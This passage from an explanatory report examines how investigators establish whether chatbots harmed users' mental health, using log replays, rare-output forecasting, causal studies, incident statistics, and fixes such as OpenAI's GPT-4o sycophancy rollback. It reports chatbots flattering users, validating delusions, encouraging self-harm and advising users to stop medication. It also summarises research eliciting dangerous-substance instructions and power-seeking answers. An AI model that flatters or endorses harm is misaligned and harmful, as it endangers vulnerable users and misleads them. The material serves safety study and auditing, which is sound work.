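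The two results are compatible, since OpenAI built the May tests from especially hard cases and may have tested a different model. They show how much a reliability figure depends on which conversations the company chooses to test. Neither figure measures the failure rate in real conversations, and a user's six months of conversations with ChatGPT about death may differ more from the test conversations than OpenAI's testers imagined.

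When replaying a conversation, investigators should not test a harmful reply from the 180th message as if it came from the first. They must also find out how much of the conversation the model received, because models accept a limited amount of text and some products drop or shorten old messages once a chat exceeds the limit. The log shows what the user could scroll back to, which may be more than the model received.

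### A replay, step by step

Suppose a chatbot told a user, in the 180th message of a conversation, to stop taking a prescribed drug. The user's account had memory switched on. The numbers below are invented.

Engineers first load the model, hidden instructions and filters that were in use at the time, and make sure that no update changes them during the test. Next they restore the 179 earlier messages, the notes in memory and any safety summary, all in the form the model received them.

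They then generate 200 new versions of the 180th message at the original temperature, because a single harmless reply could be luck.

The people grading the 200 replies should write down what counts as harmful before they read any, so that they don't adjust the standard to suit the result. In this case, a reply might count if it advises stopping the drug without telling the user to speak to a doctor. Suppose 24 of the 200 replies (12%) do this. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between about 8% and 17%.

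Software can grade many more replies than people can, but when the harmful reply is rare, most of the software's flags may be wrong, as with the classifiers that scan live chats. A person has to read the flagged replies before anyone can report how often the harmful reply occurs.

The engineers now remove one factor at a time. They delete the notes in memory, keep everything else the same, and generate another 200 replies. If only four are harmful, the rate has fallen from 12% to 2%, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. With only 20 replies in each group, they might have seen two harmful replies and then none, which could easily be chance. They then restore the memory and test other factors one by one, such as a shorter conversation or different hidden instructions.

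Removing one factor at a time can mislead engineers when two factors have the same effect. If the user's belief that the drug is poison appears both in memory and in the conversation, deleting only one may not change the output. Engineers can check for this by starting with a blank conversation and adding one factor at a time.

Finally, they test similar conversations with other drugs, other wording and other kinds of user, because a repair that works only on the logged conversation would not protect other users. These tests also show how far the problem extends, which the company needs to know to estimate how many users the problem has affected.

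This procedure works well for a harmful reply that investigators can identify, but less well for harm that builds up over months, as the family of Mathias Habib alleges happened in his case. A replay that begins at message 180 keeps the previous 179 messages fixed, including everything the chatbot wrote. It therefore measures how likely the reply was at that point, but not how likely the conversation was to get there.

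To study that, they have to restart from an earlier point, such as message 20, and let the conversation develop again. The user can't take part, so another model usually plays the user. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. A simulated user may give up sooner than a real one or be easier to persuade, so the results depend partly on how well the simulation imitates someone in distress.

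### What a clean result rules out

A company may replay a conversation several hundred times without seeing a harmful reply. How much this proves depends on the number of replays.

Let p be the probability of a harmful reply in one replay. If the replays are independent, the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

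If 300 replays produce no harmful replies, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 1%. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one, but a rate of one in 1,000 would produce none about 74% of the time.

The table shows the bound for larger tests and how many harmful replies 10 million similar conversations would produce if the rate equaled the bound.

| Clean replays | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful replies in 10 million conversations at that rate |
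|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to finding a rare reply. If its probability is one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But in 10 million similar conversations, users would receive it about 1,000 times on average. A company can therefore test fairly thoroughly, find nothing and still release a product that harms people.

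A replay that doesn't reproduce the harmful reply is also weak evidence that the user invented it. Investigators choose a conversation because something went wrong in it, not at random, and among millions of conversations, some will contain very unlikely replies.

The formula applies only to the conversation that the engineers replayed, under the conditions they restored. If a company runs 30,000 clean replays with the memory missing, the result doesn't show how often the harmful output would occur with the memory restored.

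### Forecasting rare replies

Running millions of tests for every possible harm would be slow and expensive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate the risk from far fewer tests.

Their method starts from the "elicitation probability" of a prompt, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records only whether one reply was harmful, so two prompts that both got harmless replies look the same, even if one would produce a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

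Small risks can add up. If the prompts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with one term for each prompt. With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of one in 100,000, the chance is about 63%. But a few unusually dangerous prompts often account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues focused on forecasting how dangerous the worst prompts would be.

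The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the fraction is two-thirds. The method then predicts about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a probability of roughly one in 460, and a probability of one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have found nothing.

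To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a company to release an unsafe model.

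Most of these tests used the probability that a model will write a specific sentence. A developer can calculate this without generating any replies, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. But the result excludes replies that give the same advice in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers generated hundreds of replies to each prompt and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

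Another of their experiments is relevant to companion and role-play sites, where thousands of operators or users may write instructions for the same model. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of hidden instructions for assistants with various jobs and personalities. They then forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make the model choose a bad answer to a multiple-choice question, such as an answer that would increase the model's own power. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open conversation.

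A developer could try the same approach on self-harm or delusions, but would have to go well beyond what the researchers tested. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test that produced them, while a forecast from 1,000 test conversations to a billion real ones would cover a million times as many. The researchers also used single prompts, while the conversations at issue in many lawsuits lasted for months. Harmful replies would be harder to identify too, because no single word shows that a reply has deepened a delusion in the way a key term can show that it contains part of a recipe.

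The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage, which only a company with access to its users' conversations can do. They also say the highest probability seen so far could serve as a live warning of how close a released model is to producing an unwanted behaviour. An operator could then act before anyone is known to have been harmed.

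### Screenshots and retired models

Sometimes the only evidence is a screenshot. People can edit or crop it, or ask a chatbot to write something shocking and capture only the answer. But a screenshot preserves the words, and sometimes the date and the name of the model. If the account still exists, its holder can open the original chat. The operator can also search its logs for the text, and a match would confirm that the chatbot wrote it.

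If no log survives but the model is still running, investigators can enter the visible part of the conversation and generate many replies. If one is similar to the reported reply, the model can produce such a reply. Not finding one shows much less, because the test lacks the earlier messages and the memory.

The developer can also calculate how likely the model was to produce the exact words, given the visible question. Any particular paragraph is extremely unlikely, so the figure is useful only when compared with those for ordinary replies of the same length. If the reply is far less likely than those, either something outside the screenshot influenced the model or the screenshot is fake, but the calculation can't show which.

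OpenAI said that the version of ChatGPT that Alice Carrier used is no longer available. The public therefore can't test it, but a company can keep a copy of a model after withdrawing it from its product. With the copy and the log, the company's engineers or a supervised outside expert could run a full replay.

Without a copy of the model, investigators can still examine the tests the company ran before release and other users' logs from the same period. If several hundred people received similar replies from the same version, the one in the screenshot becomes much more believable. Testing the model's successor shows whether people are at risk today, but not how the old model behaved, since the company may have trained the new one to avoid the problem.

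### Deletion and retention

Investigators can use these methods only if the records still exist. Users may delete chats out of embarrassment, or choose a setting that doesn't save them. Operators delete data to protect privacy and to save money. If an operator erased deleted chats after 30 days, a family that learned of a chat six weeks after its deletion would be too late to recover it.

Some records may disappear sooner than the log. If the user keeps chatting, new notes can replace the ones that were in memory at the time of the harmful reply. OpenAI's safety summaries expire. Unless the company records which experiment group a user was in, engineers may be unable to work it out a year later. Families who use a dead relative's account to question the chatbot may also change its memory, so they should export the data first if the product allows it.

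According to act legal, the European Commission wants developers of general-purpose models to collect relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because it is easily lost by the time they learn of one. Developers must keep documentation about incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This rule does not require them to keep every user's chats for that long. California separately requires certain conversations with children to be preserved.

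Keeping all records would make investigations easier, but it would also leave operators with a large store of people's private conversations. A narrower approach is to save a complete snapshot when a serious flag or complaint arrives, including the log, the memory, the hidden instructions, the model version and the classifier scores. The operator could delete all other records on the usual schedule. However, this would include the records of any harmful conversation that no classifier flagged and the user never complained about.

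Even when the records survive, the family may not be able to see them, and access to logs is now disputed in court. The company can usually start a replay the same day, but outsiders may have to wait for a judge to order the company to hand over the log.

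## Judging whether the chatbot caused the harm

With a log and a replay, investigators can establish whether the chatbot wrote a reply and how often it writes similar ones. They then have to judge separately whether the reply was faulty and whether it contributed to the harm, because a user may ignore a dangerous reply, and a reply that follows the usual guidelines may still hurt someone. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the helpline Crisis Text Line, cites a study of adults who turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported using the crisis lines that the chatbots recommended, and some found the referral distressing.

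### Faulty replies

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) lists faults that a reviewer can look for in a conversation. Some, such as enabling self-harm, are visible in a single reply, while faults such as encouraging dependence or feeding an anxious person's need for reassurance take longer to appear. The framework holds chatbots to a higher standard than untrained people, because a chatbot is always available, often seems authoritative and can repeat the same mistake with many vulnerable users.

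That standard is sensible for judging fault, but to judge causation, investigators have to compare using the chatbot with whatever the user would have done without it, such as calling a friend, searching the web or sitting alone.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. In 69 of the messages, a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Those last replies were faulty by almost any standard, but the percentages don't show what the users did because of them.

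### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot every week and their suicide rate is 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the US rate. About 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 38 a day, even if the chatbot had no effect. Nearly all would have used it shortly before they died, and some would have written to it about dying.

Now suppose the chatbot raises the suicide rate by 5%, which adds 700 deaths a year. Individual case reports could not reveal this increase, because all 14,700 would describe a death that followed chatbot use and nothing in them would identify the extra 700. The total would help only if someone knew, to within less than 5%, what the rate would have been without the chatbot. This is hard to know because the chatbot's users may be younger, lonelier or more ill than other people.

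The 700 could also be a net figure. If the chatbot caused 1,000 deaths and prevented 300, investigators might find some of the 1,000, but they would have no deaths to investigate among the 300 people it saved.

In principle, researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' risks. The constant gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the standard 5% significance level. If the yearly risks were 14 and 14.7 per 100,000, each group would need about 46 million people, followed for a year. Real trials of chatbots therefore measure common outcomes, such as mood and loneliness.

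### Weighing a single case

Drug-safety assessors face a similar problem when one patient falls ill after taking a medicine. They ask whether the illness began at a plausible time after the first dose and whether something else could explain it. They also ask whether it faded when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient took it again. If a rash follows this pattern with an antibiotic, even a single patient's case is good evidence that the drug caused it.

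The test of stopping and restarting is impossible for suicide. Timing is weak evidence, because someone who uses a chatbot every day will have used it the day before anything that happens to them. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that risk seldom appears at a single tipping point and can build over days or weeks, so an assessor may have no clear starting date. Other possible causes, such as depression or a bereavement, are often present and may be why the person was talking to the chatbot.

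The log partly makes up for this because it can show that the chatbot influenced a particular decision. Suppose a user writes that she will tell her sister tonight how bad things are, the chatbot argues against it, and she replies that she has changed her mind. An assessor could reasonably conclude that the chatbot kept her from telling her sister that night, but not that her sister would have saved her.

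Psychosis can fade and return, so re-exposure is at least possible. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who, after about two sleepless nights of intensive chatbot use, came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic drugs, and her symptoms later returned while she was using the chatbot. But she had also stopped taking the antipsychotic, so the relapse doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect.

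Improvement can be equally hard to interpret. In the same review, a 19-year-old man's chatbot encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic drugs. He improved after doctors gave him a long-acting injection, worked with him on safer chatbot use and helped restore his support from other people. Any of these could have helped.

Lack of sleep is an especially difficult alternative cause to assess, because a chatbot can contribute to it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with a fever, delusions and seven days of total insomnia. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. If the chats kept her awake, insomnia was part of how the chatbot harmed her, but it's also possible that an infection or emerging mania kept her awake and she used the chatbot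 to pass the time at night.

The link between a chatbot's advice and a harm is easier to assess when the harm is a physical injury. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man with no known psychiatric history who took sodium bromide as a salt substitute because of misinformation from a chatbot. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors know that bromide can cause these symptoms, so an investigator mainly needs to establish what the chatbot told him.

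For delusions without such a physical cause, *Characterizing the spiral* concludes that no reported case has established a causal link. The chatbot might have triggered the illness, made it worse or simply become part of it. Clinicians can still reach a qualified judgment, as in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, where they considered the chatbot one of several factors in a patient's deterioration, but not the primary cause.

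### Comparing reports about different chatbots

With a large collection of reports, investigators can look for a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible causal link. One method from drug safety is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how large a share of the reports about one product concern a particular harm with the same share for other products:

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The table defines the four terms, using invented numbers.

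| | Reports of self-harm | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot under review | a = 30 | b = 570 |
| Other chatbots | c = 40 | d = 3,960 |

Self-harm accounts for 30 of the 600 reports (5%) about the chatbot under review and 40 of the 4,000 reports (1%) about other chatbots, a ratio of 5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But all four terms count reports, and people decide whether to file a report. Suppose self-harm accounted for six of the chatbot's 576 reports, giving a ratio of about 1, until news of a lawsuit prompted 24 more people to come forward. The ratio would rise even if the chatbot had been equally dangerous throughout.

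A different user base could produce the same number. If the chatbot is a companion app popular with lonely teenagers, and its rivals mostly serve office workers, more of its users may have been harming themselves before they started using it. Investigators can partly correct for this by comparing teenagers only with teenagers, and can partly correct for publicity by looking at reports filed before the news coverage.

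The ratio can rise because a product has improved. If the company fixes a billing fault that caused 300 of the 570 other reports, self-harm accounts for 30 of 300 reports instead of 30 of 600, and the ratio doubles to 10. The ratio could also be close to 1 if every chatbot caused self-harm equally often. A high ratio is a reason to read the reports and request the logs, but it doesn't measure how much harm the chatbot caused.

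### Reports from users and psychiatric records

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Users wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of these. Four accounts, all second-hand, reported a suicide.

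Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, and the researchers could not verify any diagnosis. The accounts therefore can't show how common such harm is or what caused it, and Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection". The raters also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, was 0.52 for whether delusions were present and 0.44 for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm.

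ChatGPT appeared in 68% of the accounts, roughly in line with its popularity. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms at roughly 60% to 75% in 2024 and 2025.

The timing is more suggestive. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. But chatbot use was growing, and because the survey opened that August, people may have been most likely to report recent trouble.

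Psychiatric records include patients who never tried to report a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, most often by reinforcing delusions. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Harmful cases became more frequent over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, attributed part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He also expects that many cases are missing from the notes.

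*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, is the largest American study of this kind. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes on 215,712 patients written between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with psychosis that chatbot use had apparently worsened. Raters classified the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 cases and a "catalyst" of new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

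Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in early psychosis may be more vulnerable to chatbots. The difference may also arise because staff ask more about a patient's recent habits when the illness is new.

The 28 patients make up 0.013% of those in the study, but that figure measures how often staff recorded the problem rather than how often it occurred. Bergson and colleagues write that the figure "converges" with OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's figure covers illness from any cause, while the hospital study counted only patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made a diagnosed illness worse.

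### Which way the influence runs

People who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots because they can't sleep, feel alone or want to discuss ideas that their friends reject. In such cases, illness causes heavy chatbot use, the reverse of what many lawsuits allege. Both can be true at once. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse.

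Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested these explanations on about 390,000 messages from 19 people, drawn largely from the same collection of chat logs. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then modelled the odds that the user's next message would do so:

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, and z₁ and z₂ are the accumulated influence of earlier delusional messages from the chatbot and the user, respectively. Each z rises with a new delusional message and then decays. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ determine how strongly z₁ and z₂ affect the odds. The model fitted the data far worse without β₁z₁, whereas removing that term should have made little difference if the chatbot merely echoed the user.

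In a matching equation for the chatbot's messages, users' influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.8 turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages influenced it for longer still, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, which is unsurprising because its earlier replies are part of its input.

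This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it accounts for the order of events and the user's own history, but it doesn't prove causation. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the software labelled delusional were not, and that it missed about a fifth of those that were. If a chatbot echoed a sign of illness that the software had missed in the user's message, the echo could help predict the user's next message without having influenced it. The software also received the three preceding messages when labelling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have affected how it labelled the user's response.

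An experiment could settle whether chatbots cause delusions, but researchers would have to try to make people delusional, which Mehta and colleagues rightly call unethical. All the users in the study had suffered severe episodes, so the results may not apply to the many people who discuss strange ideas with a chatbot and come to no harm.

### Surveys and trials

Surveys reach more typical users, but most cannot separate cause from effect. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between overall use and depressive symptoms after adjusting for other factors. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the increase was slightly larger among those who used it for programming.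 Programming with a chatbot is unlikely to be worse for mental health than treating it as a friend, so these differences probably don't show how much harm each use causes.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* compared 241 people at elevated risk of psychosis with 605 at low risk. It found that 17.8% of the higher-risk group said they had discovered hidden truths about the world through AI, compared with 3.6% of the lower-risk group. AI might have encouraged these beliefs, or people prone to them might have found them in AI, as others once did in television.

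Following people over time helps to establish whether the chatbot use or the harm came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, which supports the explanation that distress leads to dependence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the role-play service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the statistical correction the researchers applied can't fully replace the missing answers.

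Controlled trials deal with reverse causation by assigning people to a chatbot at random. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

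*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found in a month-long experiment that an AI designed to seek a relationship lifted people's mood at first, but the effect faded and their psychosocial health did not improve.

Some trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app, at several institutions. After six weeks, its users reported about a third of a standard deviation more positive emotion than the control group. Moore and colleagues cite another trial, in which a generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders compared with people on a waiting list. Results for a purpose-built product may not carry over to a general chatbot that someone uses alone. Zuromski and colleagues also note that some users credit a chatbot with preventing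 a suicide attempt. These accounts deserve the same caution as accounts of harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot.

None of these trials could rule out rare, severe harm. If about half of the 183 people in the Replika trial used the chatbot, then by the rule of three, a harm affecting one user in 30 could have gone unseen. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young chatbot users over time to see how the conversations affected their suicide risk.

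### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases can't fill that gap by counting incidents. Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts. Analysts without shared definitions count different things. Raw counts don't distinguish a product that has become more dangerous from one that has gained users. People mistake missing data for an absence of harm. Totals also depend heavily on what gets reported.

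Their framework starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. Analysts then estimate harm and exposure separately and grade the evidence. They do not classify a trend if the evidence is too thin. They compare two periods rather than rely on absolute totals, because a bias that stays constant largely cancels out. Publicity about chatbots and suicide has changed over time, so the comparison offers less protection against bias here than it might elsewhere.

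Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to American users who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted conversations in which the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, and those in the OECD's monitor rose from eight to 77. Removing duplicates and stories that combined several cases left one individual case from the OECD's monitor in 2024 and three in 2025.

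They then estimated the totals from user numbers and figures published by OpenAI. Relevant conversations tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with a faulty response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%, even though the number of failures grew. This trend is "mitigating" under the framework, and the researchers estimated a 59% probability that this label was correct, after allowing for uncertainty in their estimates.

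The improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own tests. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of faulty replies by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rates OpenAI had reported for successive models. OpenAI had measured those rates on especially challenging conversations, and the researchers assumed that they also applied to ordinary conversations and to other companies' chatbots. The estimate also counts faulty replies as "harm", rather than injuries or deaths. The number of faulty replies could fall while deaths rose, for example if the remaining failures happened in longer conversations with more vulnerable people.

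## How developers fix a harmful behaviour

A company does not have to prove that a reply caused an injury before stopping its chatbot from giving similar replies. If a replay shows that a chatbot sometimes tells users to stop taking their medicine, the company already has good reason to act. Repairs can take anywhere from hours to months. Most of the fast ones change the model's input or output but not the model itself, so companies often use one to limit the damage while they work on a slower repair.

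### The range of repairs

Editing the hidden instructions is the fastest fix. The operator might add an instruction not to praise an idea without good reason, and the change can reach every conversation within hours. But the model keeps its old tendencies, and the instruction is only a few lines of an input that may also contain hundreds of earlier messages. The new wording can also affect replies on unrelated subjects, because it is part of the input for every reply.

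A fix made through hidden instructions works only on the site that uses those instructions. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it found that their responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some ways. It reported that new hidden instructions on claude.ai, its own chatbot site, had largely fixed the problem. A companion site that pays to use the same model writes its own instructions, so its users benefit only if the site adds something similar.

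Rolling back to an earlier version can take about a day if the company has kept that version ready to run. This removes a fault that arrived with an update, but it also removes the update's improvements. It doesn't fix a fault that the earlier version shares.

An output filter blocks or replaces replies that a classifier scores as dangerous. Developers can change the score threshold quickly, but training a new classifier takes longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes some newer classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Stricter filters also catch more harmless conversations. OpenAI's filters against hacking block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity on GPT-5.6 Sol as on previous models. The company acknowledged that these filters can disrupt harmless users, and it lets people retry a request on a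 less capable model. Retrying is easy for a programmer, but someone who gets a stock refusal after writing about wanting to die may not try again.

With routing, software passes a risky conversation to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Less than two months later, OpenAI reported that it was moving sensitive conversations to safer models. The faulty model still handles every conversation that the software fails to recognise as risky. Users may also notice an abrupt change of tone partway through a chat.

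Operators can limit a chatbot's memory or the length of a session. OpenAI added reminders to take a break, and a stricter operator could end a chat after a set number of messages. These limits make it harder for the chatbot's errors to build on one another. But ending a chat can leave a distressed user with nobody to talk to, and a chatbot without memory has no record that the user mentioned suicide last week.

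Retraining changes the model itself, so the repair reaches every site that adopts the new version. Retraining usually takes weeks or months, and training that improves one behaviour can make another worse. The most drastic repair is to withdraw the model, which helps only if the model people use next is safer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite objections from users who had grown attached to it.

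### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT had become overly agreeable, to the point of supporting "outright delusions".

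By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the hidden instructions late that night to reduce the effect, and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid creating new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

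The fault came from training. OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

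A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w, the honest reply scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.9w, so the honest reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.75. Now suppose the company instead adds two signals that each favour flattery by 0.4, both with a weight of 0.5. Each would pass if tested alone, but their combined weight is 1, so training starts to favour flattery.

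Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. People seemed to like the new version, but this was poor evidence that it was safe, because people often like flattery.

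Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable data and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first post on the episode rather thin. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) praised the longer second post and compared it to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI's second post identifies the decision that went wrong as well as the technical cause, which is unusual for a company writing about its own product.

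OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour issues, such as problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations. When GPT-5 came out that August, OpenAI reported "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy.

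The rollback undid the April update by returning users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Alice Carrier died more than two months later, and her mother blames GPT-4o's basic design in a lawsuit. If her mother is right, the version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault as the April update.

### The October 2025 changes

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to improve its replies to people in distress. Over the previous months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, from a pool of nearly 300 clinicians, had written ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI trained the model and tracked its performance using detailed guides to good and bad replies.

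OpenAI claimed that the update had led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. The table lists this claim with the company's other two measurements.

| Measurement | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Replies meeting the standard in hard tests, graded by software, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
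| Fall in undesired replies in hard conversations, graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The headline claim comes from the first row. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the measurement and published only the relative change. A 65% fall could mean substandard replies went from 10% of the relevant conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

The software in the second row consists of language models, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If those models graded replies against the same guides that shaped GPT-5's training, a high score shows that GPT-5 learned OpenAI's policy, but not that the policy is good for patients.

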